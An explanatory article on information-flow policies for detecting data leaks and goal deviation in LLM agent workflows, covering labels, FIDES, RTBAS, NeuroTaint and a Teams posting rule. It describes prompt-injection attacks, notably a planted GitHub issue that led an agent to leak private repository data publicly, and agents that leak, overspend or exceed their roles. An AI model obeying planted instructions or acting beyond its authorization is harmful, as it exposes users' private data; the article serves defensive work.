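# Information-flow policies for detecting data leaks and goal deviation in LLM agent workflows

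## What an information-flow policy checks in an agent workflow

An information-flow policy is a set of rules about where data in a computer system may come from, what it may influence and where it may go. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1970s for machines that held classified files, and US Department of Defense regulations influenced the formal models of the period, according to *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security*. Security researchers now apply it to agent workflows, in which one or more large language models (LLMs) carry out tasks by reading data, calling tools and passing results to each other. In these workflows, a policy needs to detect data leaks as well as agents that act against what their user asked or do work that nobody assigned to them.

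### The agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop in which an agent works. Software sends the model the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, a request for an action with named arguments, such as sending a message with a given recipient and text. The software runs the call, appends the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer.

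The model only produces text. A separate program decides whether to run any tool call in that text, and a policy check belongs at that point.

A source is any place where data enters the workflow, such as a mailbox or a web page. A sink is an action through which data leaves the workflow or changes something, such as sending an e-mail or deleting a file. Some tools are both. A web search brings in pages that strangers wrote and sends out a query that others may be able to see. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, an auditing tool that starts from a default list of sources and sinks for common agent tools and lets users add their own.

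Most computer security controls access to data at its source. Permission to read a file lets a program open it but doesn't limit where the contents go next. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares this kind of access control to a gate because it can only allow or deny access. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Denning (1976) had already objected that most access controls of her day governed immediate access to information but not the paths it could take afterwards. Agents make this problem worse because they often run on a user's account with all of that user's permissions. For example, an agent might correctly have permission to read the payroll folder and to post in the company chat, but together these permissions let it publish someone's salary.

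An outsider can exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting text in data the agent reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. Willison (2025), who coined the term, explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that instructions and data reach the model as one sequence of tokens, so it can't reliably tell whose instructions to follow. Refusing every instruction found in data would also block legitimate ones. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that tool documentation changes an agent's behaviour by design. They distinguish a useful new instruction from an attack by where it came from and how far it shifts the task.

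### Labels, and the rule for combining them

To apply rules about where data comes from and where it goes, the software records both in labels. A confidentiality label marks who may read a piece of data. The simplest scheme has two values, public and secret. A finer scheme uses a reader set, which lists the people allowed to see the data. An integrity label marks how far to trust the data. For example, a message from the user is labeled trusted and a stranger's web page untrusted.

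Labels are ordered by how much care the data needs, with public below secret and trusted below untrusted. Data may move up this order freely but not down. For example, text from a public press release may be copied into a secret dossier, but not the other way around.

When a program derives something from several inputs, the result takes the join of their labels, which is the lowest label at least as high as all of them. Denning gave the general form. If a value computed from inputs a₁ to aₙ flows into a destination b, security requires

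$$\ell(a_1) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell(a_n) \sqsubseteq \ell(b),$$

where ℓ is the label, ⊔ the join and ⊑ the order. In her example, information that mixes medical and financial records may flow only into places marked for both. She derived the structure from a demand for consistency: if a program may copy a to b and then b to c, it must also be allowed to copy a straight to c, because otherwise two harmless-looking steps would disguise a forbidden one.

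With reader sets, the join is simply the intersection. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* has an example about an office inbox. Alex asks an agent to handle his unanswered e-mails. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't authorized to see the numbers yet, has written too. A reply that the agent writes after reading both e-mails carries the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent may not send it to Marco on its own authority. Had Priya copied Marco in, the intersection would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go. (The example rests on the cautious assumption that whatever a model writes depends on everything it has read.)

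Two older models turned such orderings into rules for running programs. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed one at the MITRE Corporation in 1973 to protect confidentiality. As Denning describes the MITRE system, a process may read only data at or below its own clearance and write only to data at or above it. A process with secret clearance can read an unclassified memo but can't write to one. A few years later Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, reversed the rule to protect integrity, so that low-integrity data can't corrupt high-integrity data. Under a Biba-style rule, an agent couldn't use text from an unknown website to set the account number on a payment.

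These mechanisms don't define exactly what "no illegal flow" means, and Purdue University's *Non-interference and Non-deducibility* gives this gap as the reason for a further definition. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer supplied that definition, noninterference, in 1982. A system has this property if its secret inputs don't affect its public outputs. If it runs twice with the same public inputs but different secrets, an outside observer sees the same thing both times.

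Noninterference is a very strong requirement. Suppose an assistant reads a private calendar and then decides whether to book a meeting room on a public board. No calendar text has left, but anyone watching the board can learn something about the calendar, so the assistant violates noninterference. Denning called this an implicit flow because the choice of action carries the information. Costa and colleagues conclude that noninterference is too restrictive for agents, since it would come close to banning any publicly visible tool call after the agent has read something secret. They enforce explicit secrecy, a weaker property that covers the direct passing of data but allows an observer to infer a little from which tools the agent calls.

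Even the weaker property would make many ordinary jobs impossible if the policy allowed no exceptions. For example, a finance director may need an agent to send secret, unpublished figures to an auditor who is outside the data's reader set. Deliberate, authorized release of such data is called declassification. The counterpart for integrity is endorsement, in which someone with authority lets the agent treat a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the secure authorization of such exceptions a longstanding challenge, and many of the problems with flow policies in practice arise in that authorization.

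### A leak through a public GitHub issue

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs published *GitHub MCP Exploited*, which describes an attack that illustrates all these parts. GitHub hosts software projects in public and private repositories, and anyone can file an issue, normally a bug report, on a public repository. In the attack, the user has one public repository and several private ones, and has connected an agent to the GitHub account through an MCP server (a connector built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking models to tools). A stranger files an issue containing a prompt injection on the public repository. The user then asks the agent to look at the open issues.

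The agent, running on Claude 4 Opus, read the planted issue, fetched data from the private repositories and put it into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public one. Anyone could then read the names of the user's private projects, a plan to move to South America, and the user's salary. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* reports that the attack used no bug in the server. The agent could see private data because it was using the user's account.

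Microsoft later used a version of the case to show how labels stop it. It labels content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. The context label in the table is the join of the labels on everything the model has read so far in the run.

| Step | Label of the new data | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks about open issues | trusted, public | trusted, public |
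| The agent reads the planted issue | untrusted, public | untrusted, public |
| The agent reads a private repository | trusted, private | untrusted, private |
| The agent requests a pull request on the public repository | none: this is a sink, open to everyone | the rule stops the call |

Under Microsoft's rule, an agent whose context is both untrusted and private may not post to a public channel. The rule lets the agent read the private repository and blocks only the post. It applies whether or not the issue looks malicious. This is useful because Invariant Labs found that many off-the-shelf injection detectors missed this attack.

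Invariant Labs proposed a blunter rule that limits the agent to one repository per session. This also prevents the leak, and does so a step earlier, when the agent first tries to open a private repository. But it would also stop a developer from copying a fix from one public project to another, which leaks nothing and which Microsoft's rule allows.

However, an information-flow rule can also block an action the user explicitly requested. For example, a maintainer might tell the agent to answer a public bug report with a paragraph from the private design notes. The agent reads a stranger's issue, then a private file, then posts in public. Every step has the same labels as in the attack, so the rule blocks the reply. To tell the two runs apart, the checker needs the user's request, which the labels don't contain.

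### Leaks, departures from the request, departures from role

So a policy needs more than labels, and it has to check for three kinds of violation. A leak occurs when information flows, without an authorized release, to someone its label excludes. An agent departs from the user's request when it takes an action that doesn't serve the request or that exceeds what the user authorized. An agent departs from its role when it uses data, tools or delegations outside the set assigned to it in the workflow.

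*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a different division, with four properties. Data isolation covers leaks. Two more properties cover the user's request: whether the agent pursues an authorized objective, and whether each action serves that objective. The fourth, source authorization, concerns whose instruction the agent followed, which has more to do with how a violation began. *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the threefold division with AScope, a detector that checks intent, data flow and privilege.

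Each violation can happen without the others. *AgentCIScope* (2026) gives an example of a leak alone. Someone in human resources asks an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to send an update about a candidate, and the agent finds a background check and discloses it to the hiring manager. The agent was supposed to send an update, so only the contents were wrong. Leaks were common on the benchmark's tasks. The share of single runs with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent kit. These are test tasks, so the figures don't measure how often agents leak information in everyday office work.

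*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) illustrates goal deviation with a shopping agent that has a weekly grocery budget but orders a high-end blender the budget doesn't cover. The agent leaks no secrets, and placing orders is its job.

Departures from role are harder to notice because the outcome can still be good. Suppose one agent in a workflow looks up addresses in the staff database and another e-mails the invitations. If the e-mail agent queries the database itself, the right people still get the right invitation, but an agent that handles outside mail has accessed staff records, which the division of labour was meant to prevent. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026) states that technical success does not prove authorization, and that an agent's authority has to cover who acts and for whom, with which tool or counterparty, on what data,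 during what period and, where relevant, for what purpose.

An attacker can cause any of these failures, but so can a model's mistake or an unclear request. A planted issue caused the GitHub leak. In the hiring case, the model misjudged what belonged in an update, and Alex's request to handle his e-mails didn't specify what the agent could tell Marco. The blender might be the result of hidden text on a product page, a model that misread the budget, or a user who asked for "whatever the kitchen needs". The e-mail agent might search the staff database because of an injected e-mail, a poor choice of tool, or a request to invite "everyone in the office" that didn't say who should look up the names.

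*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies the same requirements whether a prohibited action comes from manipulation, model error or a misaligned objective. A check on the action itself can apply them without identifying the cause, but the action alone often isn't enough to determine whether it should be allowed. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a request to comment on GitLab issue 745 "that we're done", which requires only write access to one comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of issue 745, posting that comment would deviate from the new request.

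### False alarms and how to count them

A false alarm is a flag on a legitimate run or action. It can occur even when the rule works exactly as written. For example, the maintainer's reply from the design notes matched the forbidden pattern, but it was legitimate. Siu and colleagues point out that a detector will produce false positives if it treats every instruction found in data as an attack, regardless of context.

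The false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate runs or actions that a policy flags. Recall is the share of real violations that raise an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms that are real violations. The false-alarm rate and precision are easy to confuse, but a policy with a low false-alarm rate can still have low precision. Suppose that 20 runs out of 1,000 contain a violation, and that a policy flags 18 of those along with 49 of the 980 legitimate runs. Recall is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 5%, but only 18 of the 67 alarms are real, so precision is about 27%.

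The false alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per action or per run. If a policy wrongly flags one in 200 legitimate actions, and these errors are independent, then nearly one in ten legitimate runs of twenty actions will trigger at least one false alarm.

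## Labelling data and tracking it through a language model

Many false alarms start before any rule runs, when software labels data too strictly or spreads a label to data that doesn't need it. A label that is too lax can let a leak go unnoticed.

### Who assigns the labels

The server behind a tool often has more information about the data than any other part of the workflow. GitHub's server, for example, can check whether a repository is public. In 2026 Microsoft worked with GitHub to have the GitHub MCP server send a label with each tool result. The server puts the label in a metadata field that MCP already provides, so agents that don't support labels can ignore it.

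The format allows different labels for different parts of a request or result. In one of Microsoft's examples, an agent posts to a Teams channel. The request as a whole is labelled untrusted and public, but the message text is labelled trusted and readable by only two people. The GitHub server gives each result only one label. It treats everything in a private repository as trusted, which can be a mistake if, for example, a contractor has pasted text from the web into one of the files.

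For servers that send no labels, Microsoft has released an open-source gateway that sits between the agent and the server and adds them. For each tool, a developer has to describe the structure of its results, write a function that computes the results' labels from the arguments' labels, and choose a policy. So far the gateway supports selected tools in Microsoft's Work IQ servers, which connect agents to services such as mail and Teams.

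An easier option is to infer labels from the annotations that MCP tools can already carry. These are hints about whether a tool only reads data, whether it can destroy something and whether it reaches the open world outside the organization. Microsoft suggests labeling the results of open-world tools as untrusted and the results of tools that require a login as private. This takes no work per tool, but the labels are coarse. For example, a canteen menu on a company intranet would be labeled private because employees log in to see it.

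Sometimes the data itself contains enough information to label it. Costa and colleagues take the readers of an e-mail to be its sender and recipients. They acknowledge that people may have shared the e-mail more widely, in which case the reader set is too small and a rule will flag a harmless reply. They also note that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, so software could trust the address without trusting the body.

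Deciding how finely to label data is difficult because a model reads a stream of tokens that may mix several sources, whereas a conventional program has variables and files that can each carry a label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests using existing boundaries, such as those between messages, or labelling web text by the site it came from. A digital signature could justify a less strict label for documentation from a known maintainer, for example, but it would only prove who wrote the documentation, which could still be wrong or harmful.

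Finally, a model can read the content and choose a label. Costa and colleagues mention that a document could be upgraded from untrusted to trusted if a prompt-injection detector finds nothing in it. But a malicious document that fools the detector would also be labelled trusted. *APPA* (2026) limits this risk. When a tool has no label, APPA records the tool's identity in a list of unresolved sources, next to the known part of the context label. A classifier can later replace that entry with a concrete label, but only within a ceiling declared in advance. The guarantee still assumes that the classifier never chooses a laxer label than complete manual labelling would.

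Even correct labels can't protect data if a tool drops them. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which presents a defence for agents that use tools, describes a messaging service with one tool that is allowed to send private data and another that returns sent messages labelled as public. An agent could send a secret to its own user, then read the message back with a public label.

The agent's own software must also track the labels. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, has an experimental setting that updates the context label after every tool result and attaches it to every tool call. According to Microsoft, the setting enforces rules only for selected tools of the GitHub server and doesn't support other MCP servers yet. Microsoft Agent Framework, a library for building agents, includes a security module that developers can switch on in its Python version. The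 module hides untrusted results from the model, and when a call violates the policy, it blocks the call or asks a person. Microsoft plans to work with the MCP community on a proposal to add labels and policies to the protocol.

### Why labels spread

In an ordinary program, a tracker can tell from the code which values depend on which. If a line adds *a* to *b* and stores the sum in *c*, the tracker can label *c* from the labels of *a* and *b* and ignore everything else in memory. It can't narrow down dependencies this way in a language model, because the model processes its whole context at once and any token in the context can influence any token the model writes.

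Costa and colleagues therefore give each response the join of the labels on everything the model received, including tool descriptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes this as the only assumption currently available when a model combines data from several sources.

Because the software keeps adding to the same conversation, the context label can become stricter during a run but cannot become less strict. Suppose Ana asks an agent to go through three e-mails. She shares the first with Ben and Carla, the second only with Ben and the third only with Carla. After the agent reads all three, only Ana may see its context. If she then types the address of a restaurant and asks the agent to send it to Ben, the policy flags the message.

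This problem, called label creep, also occurs in older systems, but Zhong and colleagues argue that agents make it worse because any piece of data in the history could in theory affect the next tool call.

Costa and colleagues measured how an information-flow policy affects task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. They took a basic planner (the part of the software that decides what to send to the model and which calls to run), added label tracking and blocked consequential calls from untrusted contexts. With GPT-4o and no attacks, the share of completed tasks fell from 98.8% to 37.5% for banking and from 93.3% to 20% for Slack. It didn't fall for travel, because the policy allowed many of the tools those tasks needed even in untrusted contexts.

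Nobody was attacking the agent in these runs, so every task the checks blocked was a false alarm. Label creep caused some of these false alarms, but others occurred because the agent had to read untrusted text to know what to do.

### Hiding data from the planner

Costa and colleagues' planner, FIDES, reduces label creep by keeping restricted data out of the context. In their example of the problem, a user asks an agent to summarize recent e-mails about Project X and send the summary to the user's manager. One of the e-mails contains an instruction to send the top e-mail in the mailbox to an attacker.

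With the basic planner, all the e-mails enter the context and make it untrusted. The check then blocks anything the model tries to send, so the attack fails, but the manager gets no summary.

FIDES can complete the task in four steps:

1. The user's request enters the context, which is trusted and public. The model asks to read the e-mails.
2. The mail tool returns them with labels. FIDES compares the label of each part with the context label. The subjects and bodies are untrusted, so FIDES stores them in variables and shows the model only the variables' names. The context stays trusted.
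3. The model asks a second, quarantined model to summarize the contents of those variables. The quarantined model reads the e-mails, including the planted instruction, but it has no tools. FIDES stores the summary in a new variable and labels it untrusted.
4. The model requests a message to the manager and gives the name of the summary variable as the text. FIDES inserts the summary, checks the labels and sends the message.

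The model chose the tool and the recipient in a trusted context, and only the message text is untrusted. A rule can allow that combination. (A separate rule on confidentiality compares the manager with the e-mails' readers.)

The planted instruction can't redirect the message, but it can still spoil the summary, for example by making the quarantined model return an empty one. A stricter rule could require the text to be trusted as well, but it would block every summary of an untrusted e-mail, including accurate ones.

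FIDES hides only the parts that would make the context label stricter. Costa and colleagues also tested a simpler planner that hides data in the same way but has no quarantined model. In one recorded run of that planner, the user asks the agent to add Alice to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. The planner hides the channel names and messages, but the model can still see how many messages each channel has. It finds an empty channel and adds Alice by passing on the variable that stands for the channel's name, without seeing the name itself. The labels treat the number of messages as harmless, although anyone who can post in a channel could change which channel the agent picks.

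Other tasks require the planner's model to have some information about the hidden data. Suppose the user asks the agent to read three e-mails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. FIDES can have the quarantined model answer yes or no, using constrained decoding to prevent any other output. If the answer is yes, the planner's model has the event details stored in a second variable and passes them to the calendar without reading them.

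The yes-or-no answer still comes from untrusted e-mails, so FIDES adds the answer's type to its label. It orders types by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers to choices from a fixed list to free text. A policy may then let a yes or no from an untrusted source trigger a calendar entry but refuse free text from the same source, which is a limited form of endorsement. One bit is too little to carry an injected instruction, but an attacker may still be able to change the answer, and a planner that asks twenty such questions may receive twenty bits.

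### What FIDES guarantees

FIDES's policies can enforce explicit secrecy. To define it, take the tool calls that a run made and treat their combined effect on the stored data as a function *g*. Explicit secrecy requires that

$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2),$$

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are two versions of the stored data and =ᴸ means that they agree on everything public. If only the secrets differ, the same calls must leave the same public data behind.

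The definition compares the same calls in both cases, so it doesn't cover implicit flows such as the one from the private calendar to the public meeting-room board. It also leaves out clues such as the timing of calls and the size of network packets. And it relies on Costa and colleagues' assumption that nobody has tampered with the user's request, the system message or the tool descriptions.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a formal language for agent programs, argues that tracking that ignores control flow is weakest where data and control are interchangeable. An attacker might get an agent to call one tool for every 1 in a secret and another for every 0. The calls would contain none of the secret's text, but anyone who saw their order could reconstruct the secret. The calculus instead offers a form of noninterference that accounts for the randomness of language models.

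*SPA* (2026) covers implicit flows by checking a plan that includes its conditions. Every step inside an "if" takes on the condition's label as well as the labels of its own inputs. A plan to book a room on a public board if the private calendar is full would fail the check, because the condition is private. This prevents the leak but also blocks a booking the user may have wanted.

### How FIDES performed on AgentDojo

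AgentDojo contains 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks, in which an attacker tries to make the agent do something other than the user's task. Costa and colleagues paired each user task with every injection task from the same environment. The injected text was written as if the attacker knew which tools the agent had.

The benchmark has no labels, so a field was marked as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The labels therefore covered every field an attack could come from, but someone labelling a real mailbox wouldn't know which fields those are.

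Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The checks alone were therefore enough to stop the attacks, and hiding data helped by letting the agent complete more tasks.

The zeros depend on what counts as an attack. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still recorded three successes against FIDES with the checks on. Costa and colleagues reviewed such cases by hand and removed those where the check had stopped the call or the policy allowed the action. They also removed injections that only changed the agent's wording, such as one that made it praise a particular place to the user. FIDES doesn't protect against those injections, though they might matter to a user planning a trip.

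The table gives the average share of tasks completed across the four environments, without attacks.

| Planner | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, checks off | 84% | 84% |
| Basic, checks on | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES, checks off | 61% | 78% |
| FIDES, checks on | 50% | 61% |

With checks on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o and 16 points more with o1. With checks off, the extra work of handling variables lowered its completion rate by 6.3 points with o1 and 23.7 points with GPT-4o, which often confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model. With o1, an unprotected agent completed 84% of the tasks and a protected one completed 61%, though Costa and colleagues call the overall loss of utility modest.

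Many of the failures follow directly from the policy. The right calls depend on data the agent has to read first in 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, but in only 5% of tasks in the office environment. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, and the policy then blocks the payment. Constrained answers might have allowed the agent to complete some of these tasks, but Costa and colleagues left them out of the tests.

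Other failures were avoidable. In one Slack task, the user had named the channel, but the model fetched the full list of channels, which made its context untrusted.

GPT-4o and o1 are models from 2024, and Costa and colleagues published the tests in 2025. Newer models probably handle variables better, which would reduce the second kind of failure. They may also find more plans that avoid the blocks, but they can't complete a task if every possible plan breaks the rule.

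### Removing text the model doesn't need

FIDES uses labels to determine what to hide. Another way to limit label creep is to identify the parts of the context that matter for the next response and remove the rest.

Siddiqui and colleagues published a method of this kind in 2024. As Costa and colleagues describe it, the method looks for a subset of the context that produces a response similar to the one from the full context. The model then rewrites its response from that subset alone, so the new response carries only the subset's labels. Costa and colleagues report that the new response is about as useful as the original.

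The answer gets worse if the method removes important text, and the label may be too strict and cause a false alarm if the method keeps irrelevant text. In both cases, the removed text stays out of the response because the model writes the response without it.

The method's drawback is that it needs many model calls. Zhong and colleagues point out that a simple version has to try every combination of inputs, and the number of combinations doubles with each added input. A faster version still needs 16 to 64 extra calls when there are four to six levels of labels. They also object that the method labels only a single response and doesn't track the labels through later tool calls.

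RTBAS works within the agent loop. It divides the history into regions, each with its own label. Before the model acts, a screener selects the regions that the next step needs, and RTBAS joins their labels. It then masks every region whose label doesn't fit within that join, and the model chooses a tool call based on the remaining regions. If the policy forbids the call at that label, RTBAS asks the user whether to allow it.

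Suppose an agent has a user's passport number in its history, and she asks it to search for flights. The search doesn't need the number, so the screener should leave it out. RTBAS then masks the number and runs the search without asking her to confirm. If the screener wrongly keeps the number, RTBAS asks her to confirm unnecessarily. If she later books a flight and the screener wrongly leaves the number out, the booking fails because the model can't fill in the form.

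Zhong and colleagues tried two kinds of screener:

- The first is a language model that reads the history, with markers around each region, and lists the regions the next step depends on.
- The second runs a small open model over the same text and uses its attention scores, which estimate how much each output word depends on each input token. A small neural network turns those scores into a yes or no for each region. On test data, it was right 81% of the time.

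They state that a screener's mistakes can't compromise security, because the model never sees the masked text. This is true of direct copying, but the screener reads everything, so a secret or a planted instruction could influence which regions it selects and, through them, what the agent does. This is another implicit flow, like those that explicit secrecy leaves out.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated the policy. In one case, it didn't track a possible injection because the text was written by the user and therefore labelled as trusted. Without attacks, task completion fell by 10% with the language-model screener and 7.4% with the attention screener. Completion rates were much lower on Slack tasks, at 22% and 33%. Many of these tasks require the agent to read an untrusted website and act on it, so the action depends on untrusted data whichever screener is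 used. The test also skipped suspicious calls instead of asking a user, who might have approved some of them.

A second test covered accidental leaks. Zhong and colleagues wrote 37 cases involving payments, flight bookings and online shopping, and compared how often each approach prompted the user for confirmation.

| Approach | Unnecessary requests | Missed requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every call | 11 | 0 |
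| Language-model screener | 3 | 4 |
| Attention screener | 6 | 4 |
| Mask all private data and never ask | 0 | 19 |

A missed request here means that RTBAS should have asked the user and didn't. Because RTBAS masks data it considers irrelevant, a missed request will probably make the task go wrong for lack of information rather than cause a leak.

The screeners were less accurate at identifying which private data a call used. The language-model screener found the exact categories for 70% of the calls. The attention screener did so for 57.3%, barely more than the 56.7% from assuming every call uses all the data. Both screeners also roughly doubled the time and cost of the banking tasks.

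### Auditing a run after it ends

NeuroTaint, the tool from *Ghost in the Agent*, examines the log after a run and estimates which sources influenced which sinks. It can't stop a leak, but it removes nothing from the context and doesn't slow the agent down or cause a task to fail.

NeuroTaint first builds a graph that links every source to later tool calls, including through stored memory. In one example, an agent saves a confidential financial forecast on Monday and uses it in a report on Thursday, in a separate session. A tracker that discards its labels when a session ends can't connect the two events. NeuroTaint saves the labels with the forecast and restores them when the agent retrieves it.

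At each sink, NeuroTaint looks for content from the linked sources, starting with the check that needs the least computation. It searches for a unique code that it added to the source text, then for shared wording. Next, it compares meanings using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent text, with similar numbers for similar passages. It also compares the sink with small chunks of the source, because a single planted paragraph has little effect on the overall meaning of a long web page.

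These checks miss sources that affect a decision without leaving any text in the call. For example, a poisoned search result might contain an instruction for the agent to send all its findings to a certain address. If NeuroTaint finds no copied content, it prompts a language model to predict whether the agent would have made the same call with a neutral placeholder in place of the source. The confidence score is also the model's own estimate.

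The researchers tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own benchmark of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, information is meant to flow from an untrusted source to a sink. With GPT-4.1 mini as the agent, NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms in the other 200 scenarios, a rate of 8%.

Ten of the 13 flows that NeuroTaint missed involved text that no longer resembled its source closely enough to detect, mostly after repeated paraphrasing. In the other three, the source affected the agent's decision but left little trace in the call. Most false alarms came from outputs that shared a topic with the source or that the model could have written from general knowledge. NeuroTaint can therefore miss a leak by underestimating the influence of text in the context, or raise a false alarm by overestimating it.

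*Ghost in the Agent* also ran FIDES on the benchmark for comparison. FIDES found 108 of the flows, missed 92, and raised 106 false alarms. The false alarms are largely by design, because cautious tracking treats any path from source to sink as a possible flow. The misses are harder to interpret. In four of the frameworks, FIDES raised no alarm in any of the 80 scenarios, which accounts for 40 of the misses. This may reflect a problem with how the researchers connected FIDES to those frameworks more than a weakness of label tracking.

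NeuroTaint's recall also depends on the agent model, and it fell to 54.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent. However, the benchmark counts a flow as missed even if the agent never carried it out, and stronger models may have refused some of the suspicious calls. Claude Opus 4.6 was more useful as a reviewer of the runs NeuroTaint had flagged. It dismissed all 16 false alarms and wrongly dismissed only eight of the 187 real flows.

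### Measuring influence inside the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing all-or-nothing labels with labels that record how much information an output carries about each input. Storek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) at Columbia University developed a way to measure this, called geometric information flow (GIF).

A language model converts each token of its input into an embedding before processing it. GIF considers what happens when slight random noise changes the embeddings of one span of text, such as a sentence in an e-mail. If the probabilities of the next token change a lot, the span has a strong influence on the output. *GIF* (2026), the paper on the method, defines the flow as the mutual information between the noise and the next token:

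$$I(U;Y) = \mathbb{E}_U\!\left[D(\pi_U \,\|\, \bar{\pi})\right].$$

Here *U* is the noise and *Y* is the next token. π_U is the probability distribution of the next token under that noise, π̄ is the average of those distributions, and *D* measures how far apart the two are. The result is zero if the noise doesn't affect the output.

To make this practical for large models, the method calculates an upper bound from the model's Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The researchers wrote a computer-checkable proof that the method is sound. *Sightline* (2026) builds on that proof and connects the measure to the routes along which a model's attention passes information between tokens. If a span has no route to an output, its Jacobian for that output is zero.

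The proof covers only small changes to the existing text. If a planted instruction has made the model almost certain to write a particular address, a little noise might barely change that certainty, whereas deleting the instruction would change the output completely. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a response the model wrote without the text.

Storek and colleagues report near-perfect recall on benchmarks for prompt injection and privacy leaks. Recall alone doesn't show that the measure reduces label creep, since labeling every output with every input would also achieve perfect recall. Their best results come from adding a small language model that decides whether a measured flow matters. With it, GIF matched or exceeded GPT-5.5 acting as a judge, at up to 81 times lower token cost. Scores from a small model also carried over to models up to 200 times larger, so the method could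 work for commercial models whose internals aren't accessible.

A policy that uses the score needs a threshold at which an input's label carries over to the output. If the threshold is too low, inputs with only a harmless influence pass on their labels and cause false alarms. If it is too high, the output loses a label it should have kept, and because the text is still in the context, the policy can miss a leak.

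## Writing rules against leaking confidential information

A rule against leaks compares two lists of people: those who may read the content and those who would receive it. If S is the content's reader set and R is the set of recipients, the agent may send the content only if

$$R \subseteq S.$$

Costa and colleagues write this condition as S ⊑ R. Data that more people may read needs less care, so a larger reader set is a lower label, which makes the order look reversed.

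How the software finds R depends on the tool. An e-mail lists its recipients, whereas a post in a group chat reaches whoever is a member at the time. Links can also have hidden recipients. If an agent's answer includes an image from an attacker's website, displaying the answer sends a request to that website, and the requested address can contain a secret. Microsoft suggests treating displayed links as public channels unless their hosts are on an approved list.

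### Blocking a reply that reveals nothing

In the inbox example, once Alex's agent has read both Priya's and Marco's e-mails, anything it writes has the reader set {Alex}, so the rule blocks any reply to Marco. This is correct if the reply mentions Priya's sales figures.

But suppose Marco only wanted to know whether Alex could meet on Thursday, and the agent writes "Thursday works." The reply contains nothing from Priya's e-mail, but the model had read that e-mail, so the reader set is still {Alex} and the rule blocks the reply too. If the agent had answered Marco before opening Priya's e-mail, the reader set would have been {Alex, Marco} and the rule would have allowed the same reply.

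The problem is worse in a busy inbox. If ten people have each written to Alex alone, the agent can't reply to any of them once it has read two of the e-mails. Handling each e-mail in a separate conversation would prevent this. Hiding the text from the planner, as FIDES does, might also help, but Costa and colleagues' tests hid data only because it was untrusted, never because it was confidential, so their results don't show how many of these replies hiding would allow.

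### A rule for posting to a Teams channel

Microsoft has published a complete rule for posting to a channel in Teams, its workplace chat service. The rule is in Rego, a language for access policies. It asks the Teams server for the channel's members and removes everyone in the message's reader set. Anyone left over would see the message without permission. The rule then uses the first of these branches that applies:

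1. If the context is trusted, allow the post.
2. If nobody is left over, allow the post.
3. If the number of people left over is zero or more, ask a person and show the IDs of those people.
4. Otherwise, deny the post.

Microsoft's sample request is to post a message to a channel about the launch of a new model. The context is untrusted, and only two people are allowed to read the text. The rule allows the post if they are the channel's only members. If the channel has a third member, the software shows that member's ID and asks whether to go ahead.

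The number of people on a list can't be negative, so an ordinary call never reaches the final denial. An injected instruction can't publish the message by itself, but it can trigger an approval request on the user's screen.

The rule doesn't handle public content, which is labeled with the string "public" instead of a list of readers. In Rego, looping over a string gives an empty set. The rule would therefore treat every member as barred from reading the message, and the user would have to approve a post that anyone is allowed to see.

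A failed member lookup could cause a leak. If the lookup returns nothing, Rego produces an empty set of members. With no members to check, the rule allows the post. Software that stops with an error when the lookup fails would avoid this, provided it treats a missing decision as a refusal. A safer rule would explicitly allow public content and deny the post if the member list is missing or empty.

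### Releases that an attacker can't trigger

In a trusted context, the Teams rule doesn't compare readers and members, so a user can deliberately share data with people outside its reader set. Under this principle, which Microsoft calls robust declassification, the agent may release restricted data from a trusted context, but a prompt injection can't trigger the release. Costa and colleagues take the idea from a 2004 paper by Andrew Myers, Andrei Sabelfeld and Steve Zdancewic.

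Costa and colleagues argue that one can assume such releases are intentional. Although reasonable about attackers, this assumption is weak about models, since the agent in the hiring example disclosed a background check even though nobody had planted an instruction. Robust declassification would have permitted that message if the software had labelled the personnel files as trusted. Likewise, in the example of Alex's inbox, a mail rule that allowed everything from trusted contexts would let the agent send Marco the sales figures if the software trusted e-mails from colleagues.

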